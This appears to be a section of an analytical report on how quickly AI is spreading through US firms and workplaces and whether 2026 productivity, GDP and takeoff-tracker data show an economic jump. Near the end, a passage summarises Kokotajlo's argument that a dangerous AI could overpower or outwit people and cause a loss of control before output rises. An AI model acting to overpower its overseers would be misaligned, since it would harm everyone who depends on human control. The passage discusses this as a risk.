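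Weighting explains only part of the gap between the surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. That is still far below the 78% from a survey of senior executives, but Allen suggests executives may feel pressure to report using AI. People who answer the Census survey may count only substantial use, and about a tenth of them say they don't know.

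The Census Bureau has also changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", which would include a factory's office staff drafting emails. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms answering yes rose from about 10% to about 18%. Among firms with 250 or more employees, it rose from about 12% to about 30%. Most of that increase must reflect the new wording, so a chart that joins the two series would overstate the growth in AI use.

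The second change followed an executive order on terminology. Since 19 October 2026 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The share of firms answering yes was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. The new name does not seem to have confused many people, but a small effect could be hidden in those figures.

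Between the two changes of wording, the share of firms answering yes rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in a little under eleven months. If every firm eventually adopts AI, a logistic curve through those two points has a slope of about 0.5 per year. Adoption would then take nearly nine years to go from 10% to 90%, and would pass 50% around the end of 2028. That is much faster than the electric motor spread, and between the 4.4-year and 14.6-year paths discussed earlier. A 19% gain in output would then add at most about 2.2 percentage points to annual growth. But this calculation assumes that a firm gets the full gain as soon as it answers yes, and most firms are using AI too little for that.

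### How much workers use it

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed American adults about generative AI since August 2024. About 40% used it then, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Only 20% had used a personal computer three years after the first mass-market model, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*.

AI's early lead over the personal computer was smaller at work. In a working-paper version of their study, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that generative AI had spread through workplaces about as fast as the PC. In the published version, they raised their estimate of weekly use at work in late 2024 from 23% to 27% and concluded that AI had spread faster. The tracker now shows that AI reached a similar level of use at work in a third of the time the PC took.

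A faster start is unsurprising, since AI runs on computers that employers already own. The early speed is only weak evidence about whether firms will reorganise around AI any faster.

Growth in workers' use may also have paused. The share of workers using generative AI on the job was 40.7% in November 2025. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* that it reached 45.2% in May 2026, when AI was part of 6.3% of working hours. By August both figures had fallen, to 40.5% and 5.3%. The fall is larger than chance would usually produce in a survey of about 4,500 people. But the mix of respondents may have changed, and the Census figures for firms kept rising over the summer.

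Surveys also disagree about weekly use. The same survey by Bick and his co-authors put it at 39.2% of workers in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* A Gallup study put it at 28% of employees, according to Chalfant's *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (2026). Bick's survey is online, which may attract people more comfortable with new software.

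Most workers who use generative AI are light users. In November 2025, 41% of workers used it for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that the share of workers who use it is at least a fifth in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half in only 40% of occupations and for fewer than 3% of job tasks. People with similar jobs may therefore use AI very differently.

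Counts of sign-ups don't show how much people use a technology. The share of Americans using ChatGPT weekly rose from 10% to 30% in about six months, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. Around the same time, only 7.4% used it daily. Even daily users may ask it just one question and otherwise work as they did before.

Hours saved relate more directly to output. If workers used the 2.1% of hours they saved as productively as the rest, output per hour would be about 2.1% higher than without AI. Spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release, that is a little over half a percentage point a year. The share of hours saved rose from 1.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, which implies that output per hour grew by about a third of a percentage point a year over that period because of AI, on the same assumption.

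The real contribution could be smaller, because workers estimate the time savings themselves and may spend the saved time on longer breaks. It could also be larger, because an agent that works overnight may complete tasks its user would never have had time for, and people may not report that as time saved.

### What firms say AI has done

Yotzov and colleagues asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms about AI's effects over the previous three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment, and 89% reported none on sales per employee. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI in a typical week, though average use was only 1.5 hours.

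The executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% on average over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. American employees, asked the same question, expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, or about three-quarters of a point a year, which would be welcome but far too small to count as a jump. Executives know their own firms well, but they are guessing about products that do not exist yet, and the survey could not include new firms built around AI.

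The Census Bureau got similar answers from a much larger sample. In its survey supplement of November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and cuts. Of the firms using AI, 44% said it helped employees with existing work, and only 10% said it had taken over a task from an employee.

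Tabarrok also reports that 64% of these adopters changed nothing about their business to use AI. About 15% trained staff, another 15% built new workflows, and just over 1% hired people with AI skills. One would expect this if most firms are at the stage of the Taftville textile mill, which bought an electric motor but kept its old shafts and belts.

A small group of firms seems to be using AI more deeply. Among firms where AI had taken over some tasks, the share reporting "a large number" of such tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. These firms make up about a tenth of adopters, or roughly 2% of all firms.

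### Revenue

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than the use of AI at work. The writer Benjamin Todd put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so it exceeds what a fast-growing company earned over the past year.

That sum is equivalent to about 0.3% of American GDP, though some of the customers are abroad. It is less than a seventh of what the five largest builders of data centres planned to spend in 2026. Revenue is good evidence that customers value AI. But revenue can rise quickly while the number of users barely changes, because a programmer who runs several agents all day may cost an employer hundreds of times as much as a colleague who asks a chatbot to tidy up emails. Firms are also still experimenting, so high spending on AI does not prove a large gain in output.

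Revenue leaves out the value people get from AI without paying for it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites an estimate that this consumer surplus, the difference between what AI is worth to Americans and what they pay, had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026. That equals about 0.5% of GDP, which does not include it. Such estimates are rough because they usually depend on asking people how much money they would accept to give something up. Even if the true figure were three times as large, it would equal about 1.5% of GDP, too little to count as a hidden jump in output.

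### Productivity and GDP in 2026

American labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output in the business sector outside farming rose at the same annual rate, while hours worked did not change. Over the three months, productivity rose by about 1.2%.

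The bureau first estimated the rate at 3.6%, then revised it after the government raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, as Mutikani (2026) reported for Reuters. An estimate that can change by more than a point within weeks is weak evidence of a new trend, and the longer averages are much closer to normal.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9% |
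| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| End of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| End of 2007 to the end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since early 1947 | 2.2% |

Productivity growth has clearly recovered from the weak years after the financial crisis. It has averaged 2.3% a year for nearly seven years, up from 1.5%, so output per hour is about 5% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. It is less than 1% higher than it would have been at the average growth rate since 1947. Part of the recovery came before AI could have contributed much, since ChatGPT appeared almost three years into the period.

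The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives causes other than AI for the rise in productivity. Tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low, and temporary employment fell sharply. When such workers leave, average output per hour rises even if nobody has become more productive.

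In the third quarter, output per hour at companies outside finance was 5.0% higher than a year earlier, and profits per unit of output were 18.7% higher. If this lasted, it would be the best sign so far of a large change. But statisticians calculate these companies' output from incomes instead of spending, and the two methods can give considerably different results from year to year. The figures also leave out banks and insurers, which are among the heaviest users of AI. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1% over the year.

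### Investment counts before use does

Building a data centre adds to GDP before anyone uses it, but statisticians subtract the value of imported chips. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, GDP rises by $4 billion that year. If the company spends the same amount the next year, it adds nothing to growth, because growth depends on the change in spending.

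Using AI adds to GDP later and less visibly. If a law firm pays for an AI service, statisticians calculating GDP treat the payment as a cost of producing legal advice. Total output rises only if the firm produces more or better advice, or if workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

Rainey reports that in the first estimate of third-quarter GDP, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, the fastest since 2020, while imports of chips and other AI goods reduced growth. Consumer spending grew at a 3.8% rate. Because it makes up about two-thirds of GDP, it contributed roughly 2.5 percentage points to growth before subtracting the imports consumers bought. The AI boom was one of several reasons for the strong quarter, and most of its contribution came from building AI capacity rather than using it.

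The investment can also make productivity look better than it is. When demand rises quickly, firms often get more out of their existing staff before they hire, as they did in the wartime and recovery booms. The third quarter fits this pattern, with strong spending and only 63,000 new jobs a month. But the national totals would look much the same if AI had let firms do without new staff, so we can't use them to separate the two explanations.

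### Twelve indicators of a takeoff

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker, formerly called the Takeoff Tracker, monitors twelve data series for an AI-driven break, including productivity growth, interest rates and electricity generation. For each series, the lab's researchers fit a straight-line trend to data from about 1997 to 2019 and estimate how large deviations from it usually are and how long they last. They then simulate many paths the series might have taken after 2019 if nothing unusual had happened.

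An indicator counts as strong evidence of a takeoff if its latest one-year average is higher than at least 95% of these simulated paths. It counts as mild evidence if the average is higher than 80% to 95% of them, as neutral between 20% and 80%, and as evidence against a takeoff at 20% or below.

In the June 2026 version, two indicators gave strong evidence, three gave mild evidence and seven were neutral. The 1 July update reclassified real interest rates from neutral to mild evidence.

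| Reading on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; growth of labour productivity; growth of total factor productivity (TFP); energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

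Six of the twelve indicators reached at least the mild category. If nothing had changed, each would have had a 20% chance of doing so, and about two or three would have got there by luck. If the indicators were independent, six or more would get there by luck only about 2% of the time. But they are far from independent, because several measure the same shift towards computers and software.

The test also counts an old trend as evidence. The researchers hold each trend flat after 2010, so a series that keeps rising as it did before will eventually look unusual. They did this deliberately so that a persistent trend towards capital would count. But their notes describe both strong indicators as continuing historical trends, so neither points to anything new since ChatGPT. Real interest rates can also rise because governments borrow more, not only because people expect to become rich.

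The three indicators that would measure a jump directly (output, labour productivity and TFP growth) were all neutral. The third-quarter figures, which came out after this update, would probably not change the reading for labour productivity, since the test uses a one-year average and growth over the year was only 2.4%. They do support the reading for capital, since workers received 52.7% of output in the nonfarm business sector, the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

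### How large an effect the data could reveal

National statistics would reveal a jump quickly but could miss a modest effect for decades. Suppose productivity growth normally varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year, and that a change stands out once it is twice as large as the uncertainty in the average. Then

years needed = (2 × 1.5 ÷ rise in growth)²

A lasting rise of half a point, roughly what executives expect, would take 36 years to detect this way. The fastest adoption path for a 19% gain would produce a rise of 4.3 points, which would be detectable within a year. The 2026 figures are therefore strong evidence that no jump has happened yet, but they do little to show whether AI already adds a few tenths of a point.

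Supporters of the J-curve argue that even this understates AI's effect, because the accounts leave out firms' early investment in new procedures and training. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (2026) reports Erik Brynjolfsson's view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms moved from investing in AI to a "harvest phase".

The survey evidence makes a large hidden investment unlikely. If firms employing 32% of workers used AI, and about 36% of adopters changed anything to use it, then firms with roughly 12% of workers were reorganising. Even if each of those firms had taken a tenth of its staff off normal production, measured output would be only about 1% too low. Some firms may have invested more than that, but most have not yet made the investment that is supposed to produce the later gains. This weakens Brynjolfsson's claim that those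 gains have begun to arrive, and it means that if reorganising does bring large gains, most of them are still to come.

### Output as a late indicator

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2020 that output is the wrong thing to watch. He is mainly concerned with when people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe, which he thinks could happen years before world output accelerates. A new system has to spread through the economy before it raises output, but a dangerous one might only need to overpower or outwit its opponents, which could take much less time.

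His historical parallel is European colonisation. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output stayed close to its old trend until the nineteenth century. Someone who judged the importance of European ships and guns by world output would have recognised it far too late.

Kokotajlo does not claim the order is certain. He also describes one case where the most capable AI is so expensive to run that it hardly affects output at first, and another where output accelerates before any loss of control. Paul Christiano, whose doubling test appeared earlier, expects output to accelerate first. He argues that companies can develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so weaker systems would have time to grow the economy before much stronger ones arrived.

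Kokotajlo's argument is a good reason not to treat normal GDP growth as evidence that AI is weak, though it does not make an economic jump any more likely. AI capabilities have advanced a great deal since 2024 without a visible break in output, so the lag he relies on is real, at least so far. We cannot tell from economic data whether anything irreversible could happen during that lag.

### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of use

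People who follow AI closely have also been surprised by its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

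Todd reports that he had expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of the year, but by his count the two companies passed that by July.

How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been depends on the forecasters and the period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Their one large error was on a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 20 points higher than they expected. Much of the surprise Todd describes may therefore have come in 2026.

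Businesses have become better at predicting their own use of AI. A study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, described by TechInformed, compared firms' plans with what they reported six months later. In late 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. By the end of 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Adoption stayed very close to firms' plans over those months even though AI became far more capable than most forecasters had expected.
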